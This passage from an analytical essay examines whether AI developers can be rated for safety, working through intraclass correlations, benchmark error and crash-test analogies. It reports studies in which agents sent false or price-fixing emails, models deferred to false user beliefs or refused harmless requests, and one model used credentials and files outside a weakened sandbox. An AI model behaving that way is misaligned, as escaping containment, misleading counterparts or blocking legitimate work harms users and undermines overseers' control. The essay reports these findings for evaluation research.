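Premiums also can't reflect how far a disaster's losses would exceed the policy's limit, because an insurer with a $1 billion limit pays the same for a $1 billion disaster as for a $1 trillion one. Weil concedes this and proposes other measures for catastrophes, including public oversight, liability for insurers who publish false risk assessments, and a scheme that would make all frontier developers share the cost of a disaster that one of them caused.

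Like insurance, a common fund could stop developers from choosing their own assessors. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest that developers pay into a fund that would select and pay the assessors. They mention a contribution of 0.05% of capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for a leading company. Developers would no longer pay assessors directly, but an assessor that made a mistake would lose only its reputation.

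Insurance would also reintroduce ratings of developers. A policy would cover a company's activities as a whole, and the insurer would charge more to companies it considered riskier. Anyone who saw the premiums could adjust them for the size of each business and rank the companies. Weil's disagreement with the makers of today's indices is therefore about who should rate developers and what raters should lose if they are wrong.

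### How high to set the minimum

A minimum requirement gives a developer no reason to exceed it. Under the Chinese standard, a company whose model refuses 96% of the dangerous questions gains nothing officially by raising that to 99.9%. Weil similarly argues that protecting certified developers from lawsuits would encourage them to do only what earns the protection.

The level of a minimum requirement is also hard to choose. If a law had set it at the median of SaferAI's scores for safety frameworks, about half the companies would already have met it. No company would have met a minimum that combined the industry's best practices, and legislators rarely pass a law that every company in an industry would immediately violate.

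A government can raise a low minimum over time, and a rating could reward companies that exceed it in the meantime. Minimums and ratings are therefore compatible in principle. Whether a rating adds enough to be worth having depends on several questions that supporters of the different approaches answer differently:

- How much does a developer's name reveal about its models? The more it reveals, the more expensive tests a rating can save buyers.
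- Can the tests tell companies apart reliably? A score that changes with the question format or the judge may be too unstable to justify excluding a bidder.
- Do published grades push companies beyond the legal minimum? Car safety offers a long record, because carmakers face both legal standards and crash-test ratings.
- Will a rater stay honest once contracts or legal duties depend on its verdict? Credit ratings are the obvious precedent, and the same question applies to auditors and verification organizations.
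- Can a developer improve its score without improving its conduct? Audits and minimum requirements are vulnerable to this as well.
- How much error can each use tolerate? A buyer can check a doubtful score with its own test before signing a contract, so errors may matter less in purchasing than in law.

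## Does a developer's name predict how its models behave?

A developer's name helps predict how its models behave, but it is usually a poor guide for choosing between two particular models. Some companies' averages repeatedly rank near the top or bottom on different tests. But models from the same company can differ so much that, when two companies' models are compared, the better-behaved one often comes from the lower-ranked company. In one study of business emails, the companies' averages were closer together than they would typically be by chance.

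Four studies published between October 2025 and August 2026 are directly relevant to this question. The largest covers 25 models, so all the estimates below are rough.

### What the intraclass correlation means for a buyer

A company's models have some behavior in common, because the same people train them with similar data and methods. Each model also has peculiarities of its own. Let D be the between-developer variance of the companies' true averages and M the within-developer variance. The intraclass correlation is then

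ρ = D / (D + M)

M is easy to estimate: take the variance among each company's models and average it over the companies. D is harder, because the companies' averages would differ a little even if the company made no difference. Each average covers only a few models, and one company may just have had bad luck with one of them. If every company has k models, chance alone gives the averages a variance of about M/k. The standard method therefore takes the observed variance of the averages, V, and subtracts that amount:

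D ≈ V − M/k

In the scattered half of the invented example, Company A's models give in to pressure in 2%, 5% and 23% of conversations, and Company B's in 10%, 25% and 55%. The variance is 129 for A and 525 for B, so M is 327. The averages, 10 and 30, have a variance V of 200. D is 200 − 327/3 = 91, and ρ is 91 / (91 + 327), or 0.22. When V is smaller than M/k, D is negative, and researchers usually report ρ as zero.

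ρ may be easier to understand as a probability. If we pick two companies at random and then one model at random from each, the chance that the company with the better true average also supplies the better model is ½ + arcsin(√ρ)/π, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

| ρ | Chance that the better company's model is the better one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 60% |
| 0.22 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
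| 0.8 | 85% |
| 0.98 | 95% |

Even at 0.5, a buyer who chooses by company name picks the worse model a quarter of the time. Real buyers would do slightly worse than the table shows, because nobody knows the companies' true averages.

### Some companies keep their place

Some of the evidence for a company effect comes from Bosnjakovic, who compared models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on nine main dimensions of behavior, including how far a model defers to a user who claims authority and whether it presents two sides as equal when the evidence favors one. The models filled in blanks in short scenarios by choosing from five options, which Bosnjakovic had already scored from 1 to 5. Other blanks were decoys meant to hide what the test was about.

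The companies' models differed significantly on seven of the nine dimensions, and Google's repeatedly scored worst. Google's models deferred more than any other company's to users who claimed authority, averaging 1.93 compared with 1.59 for Anthropic's. They were also the most likely to adopt a user's false belief and to match a user's emotional tone, and they showed the most false balance and overconfidence.

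The developer in first place varied more from one dimension to another. Anthropic's models deferred least to authority, but OpenAI's were best at giving stronger evidence more weight. The gaps were also modest, at less than 0.4 points on the 1-to-5 scale. The companies didn't differ significantly on two dimensions, including whether a model keeps the peace at the expense of the truth.

These results also aren't independent, because they all come from the same models. A company with one unusually deferential model could look bad on every dimension that involves deference. Google's repeated last place is good evidence that the models tested behave consistently across topics. Only tests of new models could show whether a company's next release would rank the same. The same limitation applies to Parikh's pressure tests, in which Anthropic came first and Meta last of four companies on both sets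 of scenes.

*Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) found that how strongly a model favors a value depends on its developer for some values but not for others. The researchers generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two values. In one, an internet company asks whether it should charge poorer communities less, which sets fairness against profit. AI judges scored the answers of 12 models from 0, strongly opposed to a value, to 6, strongly in favor. In more than 70,000 of the requests, some models favored a value that others opposed.

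On the scenarios with the most disagreement, Anthropic's Claude models gave more weight to ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity than other models did, while OpenAI's models tended to favor efficiency. Claude models also refused requests up to seven times as often as other models. Business effectiveness and social equity showed no clear pattern by company, even though individual models differed considerably on both.

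Some of these contrasts may depend on how the researchers set up the test. They took their list of values from Claude's conversations and mainly used Claude models as judges, and several of them worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship program. The results also mention only one Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its preference for emotional depth could be common to Google's models or specific to that one.

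Zhang and colleagues offer a partial explanation for why a company's influence is uneven. Developers train models to follow a written specification, whose rules can conflict. OpenAI's specification, for example, tells models to assume good intentions but also restricts dangerous information. When a user asks for something risky that has a legitimate research use, no answer satisfies both rules. The researchers tested five OpenAI models against this specification, and all five broke it 5 to 13 times as often in scenarios where the 12 models disagreed strongly. If unclear rules are the cause, a company's name should predict behavior best where its rules are clear. But the researchers caution that differences in training data and methods probably contribute too.

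### How much one company's models differ

Bosnjakovic reported low intraclass correlations, between 0.005 and 0.040, but these measure the company's share of the variation among single answers, while a buyer needs its share of the variation among models. For deference to authority, the company accounted for 2.7% of the variation in answers, the scenario for 41.2%, and everything else for 56.1%. A buyer compares models on the same scenarios, so differences between scenarios cancel out. If the remaining 56.1% were pure noise, averaging over 50 scenarios would shrink it to about a fiftieth of its size, and the company's share would rise to about 70%. The share would stay far lower if much of the 56.1% came from lasting differences among one company's models. Bosnjakovic didn't separate those differences from noise, so the share a buyer needs can't be calculated from the analysis.

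The study also reported some very small p-values, including one of about 3 in 100 million for differences in how companies' models discuss economic inequality. It covered too few models to produce a p-value that small, so the test must have treated each answer as a separate data point. Testing many answers can show that these particular models differ, but a researcher would need to test many models to show that the companies do.

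Bosnjakovic's conclusions go further than this. In the February 2026 abstract, which mentions nine models, Bosnjakovic warned that relying on one company risked creating "recursive ideological echo chambers". The abstract in the full text is milder, but in it Bosnjakovic still calls alignment "a durable provider-level signature" that may compound when one company's models work together. The analysis didn't separate the company's influence from that of each model version, so it doesn't establish that the signature is durable.

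The strongest evidence against a company effect comes from a business simulation. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied 2,583 emails between AI agents running competing vending-machine businesses. Usually four agents shared a location for a simulated year, each starting with $500. They could set prices, buy stock, email each other and transfer money or goods. Their instructions were to run a profitable business, with no mention of honesty or collusion.

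An AI judge looked for emails that contained manipulation, threats or proposals to fix prices, and a program checked factual claims against the simulation's records. Together they flagged 12.6% of the emails. About two thirds of these contained a false factual claim, often about a past payment. Many of these claims could have been careless errors. The judge read the available reasoning behind 131 of the emails with false claims and found no confirmed intent to deceive. A customer could still lose money if its agent kept making such mistakes.

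The 13 models came from four companies. xAI had only one, so it can't contribute to an estimate of within-developer variance. These are the results for the others:

| Company | Models | Average share of emails flagged | Standard deviation among its models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | 15.24% | 12.67 points |
| Google | 4 | 11.86% | 4.62 points |
| OpenAI | 3 | 11.19% | 12.82 points |

In Li and colleagues' data, the standard deviation among a company's models averages 10.04 points, more than four times the 2.17 points among the companies' averages. They conclude that the company isn't the main source of differences in these rates. The comparison overstates their case, because averages naturally vary less than single models. It would be fairer to compare the variation among the companies' averages with the variation expected by chance.

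To work that out, first combine the three within-company variances, giving more weight to companies with more models:

M = (4 × 12.67² + 3 × 4.62² + 2 × 12.82²) / 9 ≈ 115

If the company made no difference, all 12 models would be random draws from one pool. The variance would then be 115/5, or 23, for an average of five models, 29 for an average of four, and 38 for an average of three. The mean of these variances is 30, so the standard deviation between the averages would be about 5.5 points. The observed standard deviation is 2.17 points, less than half as much, which gives a variance of about 4.7. D is therefore about 4.7 − 30 = −25, so the estimate of ρ is zero.

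If the company made no difference, the averages in the table would still be at least this far apart about 84% of the time. Anthropic's higher average is therefore no reason to expect its next model to do worse than OpenAI's. Even if the averages reflected a real difference between the companies, an Anthropic model would have a lower rate than an OpenAI model about 41% of the time. The averages are 4.05 points apart, while the difference between two randomly chosen models, one from each company, has a standard deviation of about 18 points (√(12.67² + 12.82²)). The 41% assumes that rates follow a bell curve, which is only a rough fit because a rate can't go below zero.

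The estimate of zero comes from only 12 models, and the 95% confidence interval for ρ runs from 0 to about 0.6, so the company could still matter a good deal. The simulation may also exaggerate the differences among a company's models. Agents had 1.65 times the odds of sending a misaligned email if the recipient had recently sent them one, and 1.58 times the odds when they were short of stock. A model's rate thus depends partly on which rivals it met. Some models also sent few emails (one sent only 21), which adds noise to their rates.

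### Which models go into the average

When companies have only a few models each, a single model can decide a company's place in the ranking. In the email study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate of all 13 models, with 38.1% of its emails flagged. Without it, Anthropic's average would fall from 15% to roughly 10%, and the company would go from the highest average of the three to the lowest. This isn't a reason to prefer the ranking without Sonnet 4.6, because removing a company's worst model always improves its average.

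*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games from experimental economics. Ten were cooperation games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The most cooperative model, Claude Opus 4.6, cooperated 71.5% of the time, and the least cooperative, GPT-5 Nano, 1.5%. More cooperation isn't always better, since two sellers who cooperate on prices are colluding, but a buyer who sends an agent to negotiate would want to know how cooperative it is.

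Anthropic's models cooperated 60% of the time on average, Google's 35%, DeepSeek's 34% and OpenAI's 30%. Affonso calls the company the dominant predictor of cooperation. The other three developers had only one model each, so they can't help to separate the effect of the company from that of the model. For the four companies above, a version of the formula that allows for unequal numbers of models gives these results:

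| Models included | Number of models | Estimated ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All models from the four companies | 22 | 0.32 |
| The same, without Anthropic | 16 | 0 |
| Only the models Affonso calls frontier | 9 | 0.66 |
| Only the others, mostly cheaper models | 13 | 0 |

With all 22 models, ρ is 0.32, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to about 0.9. Without Anthropic's models, ρ drops to zero. OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%, so knowing which of these two companies made a model barely helps predict how cooperative it is, while knowing that Anthropic made it helps more. Summarizing these results as "developers differ" may therefore be misleading, because only one developer differs from the rest.

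Affonso found the same pattern in the models' written reasoning. He converted the text that models wrote while choosing their moves into lists of numbers, so that similar wording gave nearby points. On average, models from different companies were 1.33 times as far apart as models from the same company. When he removed Anthropic's models, the ratio fell to 1.0, so models from the same company were no more alike than models from different companies.

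The company also mattered much more among the frontier models than among the cheaper ones. All four of Anthropic's frontier models cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time, more than any frontier model from OpenAI or Google. But its two cheaper models, both versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, cooperated only about 40% of the time, less than OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. A buyer who chose Haiku based on Anthropic's overall average would have overestimated how often it cooperates.

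Part of the gap between Haiku and the larger Claude models comes from the study's design. The frontier models played only against fixed strategies, such as copying the opponent's last move, while the cheaper models also played against each other. Claude Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, compared with about 50% for Haiku's. Since most models return cooperation, that difference would raise Opus's cooperation rate. It would also raise Anthropic's average, because four of its six models were in the frontier group, compared with three of OpenAI's eight.

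Models from one company may share a particular habit even when their averages differ. In the ninth of ten rounds, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30%. Neither cooperated at all in the last round, when the other player could no longer retaliate. The habit isn't unique to Google, since GPT-4.1 also stopped almost completely in the last round, though Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time. Anyone using an agent to manage a contract with a fixed end date would learn more from last-round behavior than from the overall averages.

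### How quickly a company's models change

Rankings describe models that exist, and a company's next model can behave very differently. Affonso's results include three generations of small models from both OpenAI and Google:

| Generation | OpenAI | Cooperation | Google | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% |
| Middle | GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% |
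| Newest | GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% |

In the oldest pair of models, OpenAI's was much more cooperative than Google's. Two generations later, Google's was more cooperative, by an even wider margin. A buyer who relied on the first result to choose between the newer models would have picked the less cooperative one.

Cooperation fell about eightfold among OpenAI's Mini models. Affonso's figure of a 33-fold decline compares GPT-4o Mini with the smaller GPT-5 Nano. OpenAI's larger models followed no steady trend: GPT-4.1 cooperated 53.7% of the time, GPT-5.3 23.0% and GPT-5.4 48.4%. Google's larger models became less cooperative between Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, while its Flash models had been becoming more cooperative. A buyer therefore couldn't have corrected the forecast by extending each company's trend.

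A developer's models can also differ widely in behaviors that matter more directly for safety. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain a model. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, compared with 3.1% for its successor, Mythos 5.2, and 3.3% for another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5. The average of the three is 15%, which is far from the rate for any of them.

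This improvement may reflect a deliberate effort by Anthropic. A company that reliably fixes faults would deserve credit, but a customer still running Mythos 5 wouldn't benefit until it upgraded. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes refused harmless requests and that later Claude models did this much less often. In both cases, a customer would have learned more from the version number than from the company's name.

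### Who needs the average and who needs the model

A stable ranking of companies can be a weak guide to single models because averaging removes most of the differences among them. Suppose that ρ is 0.2 and that a tester averages 20 models from each company. The part of the variation in those averages that reflects real differences between companies is

20 × 0.2 / (1 + 19 × 0.2) = 0.83

If the companies didn't change, the tester could repeat the exercise with 20 new models per company and get a similar order, because the ranking accurately reflects company averages. But individual models vary around those averages, so a buyer who picked one model from the better of two companies would still get a worse model than one picked from the other company about 35% of the time. Both results follow from the same ρ.

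An insurer that covers everything a developer sells can use the developer's average, because the insurer's losses depend on all the models together. A government office deciding which developer to inspect first can use it too, but would need more than the two to eight models per company in these studies. For both, changes over time are a bigger problem than differences among current models, because last year's average may describe products the company no longer sells.

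A buyer choosing one existing model can usually learn more from a short test of it than from its developer's name. In the email study, a company's models typically lay about 10.7 points from its average. If a model's true rate is 15%, the rate in a sample of 11 emails would be off by about as much, so testing 11 emails would be about as informative as knowing the company's true average. With 100 emails, the buyer should give the test about 90% of the weight and the company's average the rest. Emails from one simulated business resemble each other, so a real test would need more of them, but probably not so many that the company's name became the better guide.

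The company may also matter to someone who uses one model to check another. If a company's models share a fault, a second model from that company could miss the first one's mistakes, so Bosnjakovic recommends choosing a checker from a different developer. That costs little and is probably sensible for faults that a company's models tend to share, such as a habit of deferring to users. Where ρ is near zero, a checker from another company is as likely to have the same fault as one from the same company, so the buyer would have to test both the model and its checker for that fault.

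## Are the scores reliable enough to separate companies?

Testing a model is more informative than knowing who developed it only if another competent tester would get roughly the same result. Current behavioral scores usually meet that standard for the best and worst models but often don't for those in between. There is very little evidence that models with better scores cause less harm in real use.

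Petrova and Burden (2026) ran one of the broader tests in *Pressure Reveals Character*, putting 24 models from nine companies through 904 scenarios. An AI judge scored each conversation from 1 (failure) to 5 (exemplary). Claude 4.5 Sonnet came first with 4.66 and Mistral Large 3 last with 2.92, but only 0.55 points separated the 6th model (4.00) from the 18th (3.45).

Averaging these scores by company gives a similar result. Anthropic (4.55) and OpenAI (4.08) are well ahead and Mistral (3.04) is well behind, but DeepSeek, Google, xAI and the Chinese developer Moonshot all fall between 3.72 and 3.81. Whether a buyer should care about the order of those four depends on how large the errors in the scores are.

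### Where the errors come from

Scores depend on which scenarios the tester chooses. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, measured this effect with five public tests of whether models go along with harmful requests. Each test has its own requests and its own scoring method (a judge model and its instructions). The researchers ran 13 open-weight models on all five sets of requests and scored every answer with all five methods. With the scoring method held fixed, a model's rate of unsafe answers typically had a standard deviation of 9.9 percentage points across the five sets of requests.

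Safety scores also depend on how requests are worded. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compares rephrased versions of the same harmful requests, including some in Chinese or a mixture of languages, and concludes that testing one standard wording understates how much a model's safety varies. Misreadings by the judge that scored the responses probably don't explain this, since its scores agreed closely with people's in every language (0.81 or higher, where 1 is perfect agreement).

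Scores also depend on how the judge's instructions are worded. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave one judge 12 versions of its instructions and had it grade six models' answers to 400 harmful requests. The measured rate of harmful answers moved by up to 24 points, but the order of the models changed much less. On average, fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models swapped places between two versions. A judge that is harsher on everyone lowers all the scores without changing the ranking, but it could still disqualify a company from a tender that requires a minimum score.

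Changing the judge model as well can have a larger effect. In one of Khan and Hadfield-Menell's five tests, 97% of the answers were rated unsafe under the original judge, compared with between 12% and 45% under the other four scoring methods. Across the tests, scores had a typical standard deviation of 15.5 points when the scoring method changed and 9.9 when the requests changed. Changing the scoring method had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models, and the researchers call the comparison suggestive because their sample was small. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places in the ranking, but one model adapted for finance ranged over nine places.

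Scores seem to depend less on the choice of judge when judges have a clear answer key. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a test of how well models understand physical risks, gives its judges fixed reference answers and criteria. Replacing the judge changed no model's score by more than 1.5 points. But one replacement changed the order of three models whose scores had been within 1.9 points of each other.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimates how much each source of error contributes. Three AI judges repeatedly labeled 141 answers as safe or unsafe, under five wordings of their instructions and three settings for randomness, producing 50,760 judgments. Disagreement between judges about particular answers made up 43.9% of the variation. Wording and randomness contributed less than 5% each.

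The small share for wording can be consistent with Zhang's 24 points. Zhang's figure is the largest shift among 12 versions, some of which had a different structure, while Messing used five close paraphrases and calls the resulting estimate a lower bound.

The tester also has to choose software and settings. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, varied the prompt template, the randomness of the answers, the number of worked examples, and whether the software scored a model's written answer or the probabilities it gave to each option. This gave 48 configurations on each of four tests and 12 on a fifth. For any two models, they counted the configurations in which the first scored higher (*N*₊) and those in which the second did (*N*₋). Their measure of instability is

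ρ_flip = min(*N*₊, *N*₋) / number of configurations

The measure is 0 if the order of two models never reverses and 0.5 if the configurations split evenly. It was 0.48 for the least stable pair on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. On XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless requests, a tester could produce all six possible orders of the three models by changing the configuration.

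This is weaker evidence about leading models than it sounds, because all three models were small (7 to 9 billion parameters) and open-weight. If they were similar in quality, small changes could easily reorder them. Some configurations also measure different things. The TruthfulQA figure fell to 0.36 with written answers only and to zero with probabilities only. XSTest produced five of the six possible orders without the most random setting. The study shows that settings can reverse a ranking, but not how often they would reverse one between, say, Anthropic and Mistral.

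Repeated runs usually matter less than the choices above. Models pick their words partly at random, so the same scenario can turn out differently when it is run again. Messing estimates that using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and repeating every judgment eight times would cut it by only about another 3%, at 120 times the original cost.

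Finally, a model's name doesn't fully identify the system that answers. A hosting company can add a filter or hidden instructions, or store the weights less precisely to save memory, without changing the name. Li, Fan and Zhuang found that storing weights less precisely typically changed a score by 1.7 points, but in one case by 20.7. The order of their three models stayed the same in 17 of 18 comparisons. A buyer should therefore test a model through the service it plans to use, and test it again from time to time.

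### How likely two models are to be in the wrong order

Suppose Model A scores 3.80 and Model B 3.70 on a test with 904 scenarios. In a sample of Petrova and Burden's conversations, the judge's scores had a standard deviation of 1.39, so each model's average has a standard error of 1.39/√904, or about 0.046. The gap between two such averages has a standard error of √2 × 0.046, or 0.065. If we had no other reason to favor either model, the chance that B is really better would be about 6%. (Both models face the same scenarios, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower.)

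That calculation covers only the error from the choice of scenarios. If the choice of judge, wording and settings adds a standard error of 0.10 to the gap, the total is √(0.065² + 0.10²), or 0.12, and the chance that the order is wrong rises to 20%. An added error this large is plausible, because leaving it out understates the total standard error by 45%, close to the 43% understatement that Messing found with the usual method in the safety test.

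If the only error came from the scenarios, halving it would take four times as many, or 3,616. With the second error included, no number of scenarios would be enough, because that error stays at 0.10 however many the tester adds. The tester would also have to average over several configurations, each with its own judge, wording and settings. If *N* is the number of scenarios and *K* the number of independently chosen configurations, then

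(standard error of the gap)² = 2 × 1.39² / *N* + 0.10² / *K*

| Scenarios | Configurations | Standard error of the gap | Chance that the order is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 904 | 1 | 0.12 | 20% |
| 3,616 | 1 | 0.11 | 17% |
| 904 | 4 | 0.08 | 11% |
| 3,616 | 4 | 0.06 | 5% |

The two middle rows require the same number of judgments, but adding configurations helps more than adding scenarios. In a smaller test, adding scenarios can help more. With Messing's 141 answers, collecting more answers was the best use of extra resources.

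In Petrova and Burden's ranking, DeepSeek V3.2 scores 3.80 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 scores 3.81. Even counting only the error from the scenarios, there is about a 44% chance that their order is wrong.

### Is there one quality to rank?

An overall ranking is most useful if models that do well on one behavior also do well on others. Petrova and Burden found that they mostly do. Their scenarios cover 37 behaviors, such as flattery, privacy protection and sabotage, and the average correlation between two behaviors was 0.54. They also used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation among models. It accounted for 60% of the variation, and they interpret it as a general alignment factor. Self-preservation was the only behavior that didn't fit the pattern.

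OpenAI researchers got a much weaker result. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations. The average correlation was 0.107, and the first component accounted for 28% of the variation. The researchers still read this as evidence of some shared structure because both figures are higher than chance would produce.

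The two results have different implications for a buyer who cares about one particular behavior. If *r* is the average correlation between tests, the average of *k* tests should correlate with one further test at about

*r*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The correlation between a model's overall score and its score on a given behavior is 0.73 with Petrova and Burden's figures and 0.29 with OpenAI's. Jagadeesh and colleagues got almost exactly the lower figure, 0.288, when they predicted each evaluation from the other 32. If scores follow a bell curve, the model with the better overall score in a pair would also be better on a given behavior about 76% of the time at a correlation of 0.73, and 59% at 0.29. A hospital worried about privacy could get some use from the first ranking, but the second would be little better than a coin toss.

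The test format and the judge probably explain part of the disagreement. Petrova and Burden scored all 37 behaviors on the same scale with the same judge, so any general preference the judge had would make the behaviors look more closely related than they are. The 33 evaluations came from many designers and used different grading methods. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests and found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two tests about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

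The choice of models also affects the correlations. Petrova and Burden's models ranged from small open-weight models to the best commercial ones, and large differences in general quality push all the correlations up. OpenAI's models may be more alike, which would lower the correlation. But for this alone to reduce it from 0.54 to 0.107, the spread in general quality would have to shrink to about a third of its size. The four OpenAI models in Petrova and Burden's test had a standard deviation of 0.39, not far below the 0.48 for all 24 models, so similarity among OpenAI's models is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

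The general factor may also partly reflect capability. It correlated at 0.72 with an index of model capability, so capability would account for about half of its variation. A buyer who already plans to buy a highly capable model would therefore learn less from the overall alignment score than its wide range suggests.

Even tests of the same subject can rank models differently. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that different tests ranked models similarly on fraud (average correlation 0.84) but not on privacy (0.29). *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) finds that several separate tendencies predict models' answers to HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, far better than a single tendency to refuse does.

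### Weights can decide who comes first

When tests don't agree closely, the order of an overall ranking depends on how much each test counts. In the invented example below, each company has a score out of 100 on each of three tests. The last four columns show its overall score when all tests count equally and when each test in turn counts double.

| Company | Honesty | Privacy | Resisting attacks | Equal weights | Honesty double | Privacy double | Attacks double |
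|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 66 | **72.0** | **76.5** | 69.0 | 70.5 |
| B | 65 | 88 | 60 | 71.0 | 69.5 | **75.3** | 68.3 |
| C | 62 | 64 | 84 | 70.0 | 68.0 | 68.5 | **73.5** |

Each company comes first under at least one set of weights, even though the test results stay the same. If one company had the best score on every test, it would come first under any weights. A buyer can therefore check the separate scores first and argue about weights only if different companies lead on different tests.

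A tester can also set weights without meaning to. Petrova and Burden rank models by the share of all 904 scenarios they pass. They wrote 239 scenarios about manipulation and 75 about resisting attacks, so manipulation counts about three times as much. Anthropic's models did best overall, but OpenAI's averaged 4.43 on resisting attacks and Anthropic's 3.92. A buyer whose product faces hostile users might reasonably rank OpenAI above Anthropic.

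Even the choice between a pass rate and an average score can change a company's rank. xAI's Grok 4.1 ranks eighth by the share of scenarios it passed, but would rank eleventh by average score.

### Do better scores mean less harm?

A test is *reliable* if repeating it gives similar results, and *valid* if it measures what people use it to judge. Adding scenarios and judges can make a test more reliable without making it valid.

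BBQ is a common test of social bias. In one question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym and must answer which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is also often the only bias result that companies report for a new model.

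For most buyers and regulators, the most important evidence would link scores to harm in real use, but very little exists. Petrova and Burden leave the comparison of scores with incident reports and user complaints to future work. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) checks whether tests of AI agents predict an outside measure of how well models resist attempts to bypass their safeguards. One test, AgentHarm, correlated with that measure at 0.72, while two others showed no significant link. But AgentHarm and the outside measure both record whether a model complies with harmful requests, so the correlation is closer to agreement between two tests than to evidence about harm.

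The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark performance alone doesn't reliably predict behavior in real use. It describes error-prone models that scored about as well as more reliable ones. It also cites a medical study in which models with strong scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. But the study doesn't show that models with worse scores would have done as well.

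The size of any link between test scores and real-world harm is also unknown. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 safety tests, notes that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm it causes. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build such tests and found a gap between how useful the tests are meant to be and how much they help evaluate products in use.

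Public incident reports are probably too few to settle the matter soon. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 for all AI systems. If two companies' models got equal use and one caused 20% fewer incidents, researchers would need about 180 incidents from one company and 144 from the other to distinguish that difference from chance at the usual standard. That is about 324 in total, more than the whole database recorded that year. Use also isn't equal, so a popular model could have more incidents simply because more people use it.

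Large customers could collect better evidence themselves. For example, a group of hospitals could check about 18,000 patient summaries from each of two models to detect a difference between one that made serious errors in 1% of summaries and one that made them in 0.8%. Repeating this for several models would show whether those with better scores made fewer errors in that job.

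## What crash-test ratings teach

Car safety researchers have evidence that AI testing lacks, because they can compare a car's rating with police and hospital records of who got hurt in it. These comparisons show that highly rated cars protect people better in serious crashes. But the ratings identify bad cars much more reliably than they rank good ones.

A *new car assessment program* (NCAP) crashes new cars and publishes how well each one protects people. The US program began in 1978. ANCAP, which serves Australia and New Zealand, published its first ratings in 1993, and Euro NCAP followed in 1997. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by American car insurers, runs its own tests.

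### From a crash to a star rating

GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2005), a review by the US Congress's audit agency, describes how the American program worked at the time. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) picked models that it expected to sell well or that had changed since the last test. It bought the basic version of each from dealerships, so carmakers couldn't supply specially prepared cars. In the frontal test, a contractor towed the car into a solid wall at 35 mph, with a dummy the size of an average man in each front seat. The legal safety standard used a 30 mph crash, which involves much less energy.

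Sensors recorded the forces on each dummy's head and chest, and NHTSA used data on human injuries to turn these into a probability of serious injury. Suppose the readings imply a 10% chance of a serious head injury and an 8% chance of a serious chest injury. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one of these injuries is 1 − 0.90 × 0.92, or about 17%. This car would get four stars, the rating for a chance between 10% and 20%.

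A full European assessment uses at least six cars, destroys four of them and costs several hundred thousand euros, according to Euro NCAP. It also covers pedestrians, cyclists and systems that help a driver avoid a crash. To get a given number of stars, a car must reach a minimum score in every area, so its weakest area limits its overall rating. The AI Safety Index instead averages scores across its domains. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety in July 2026, so under the European rule none could have got more than a D+ overall.

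Every Euro NCAP rating carries the year of the criteria that the car had to meet. The criteria get stricter every three years. Ratings expire after six years because, Euro NCAP explains, the standards have changed, even if the car is still the same.

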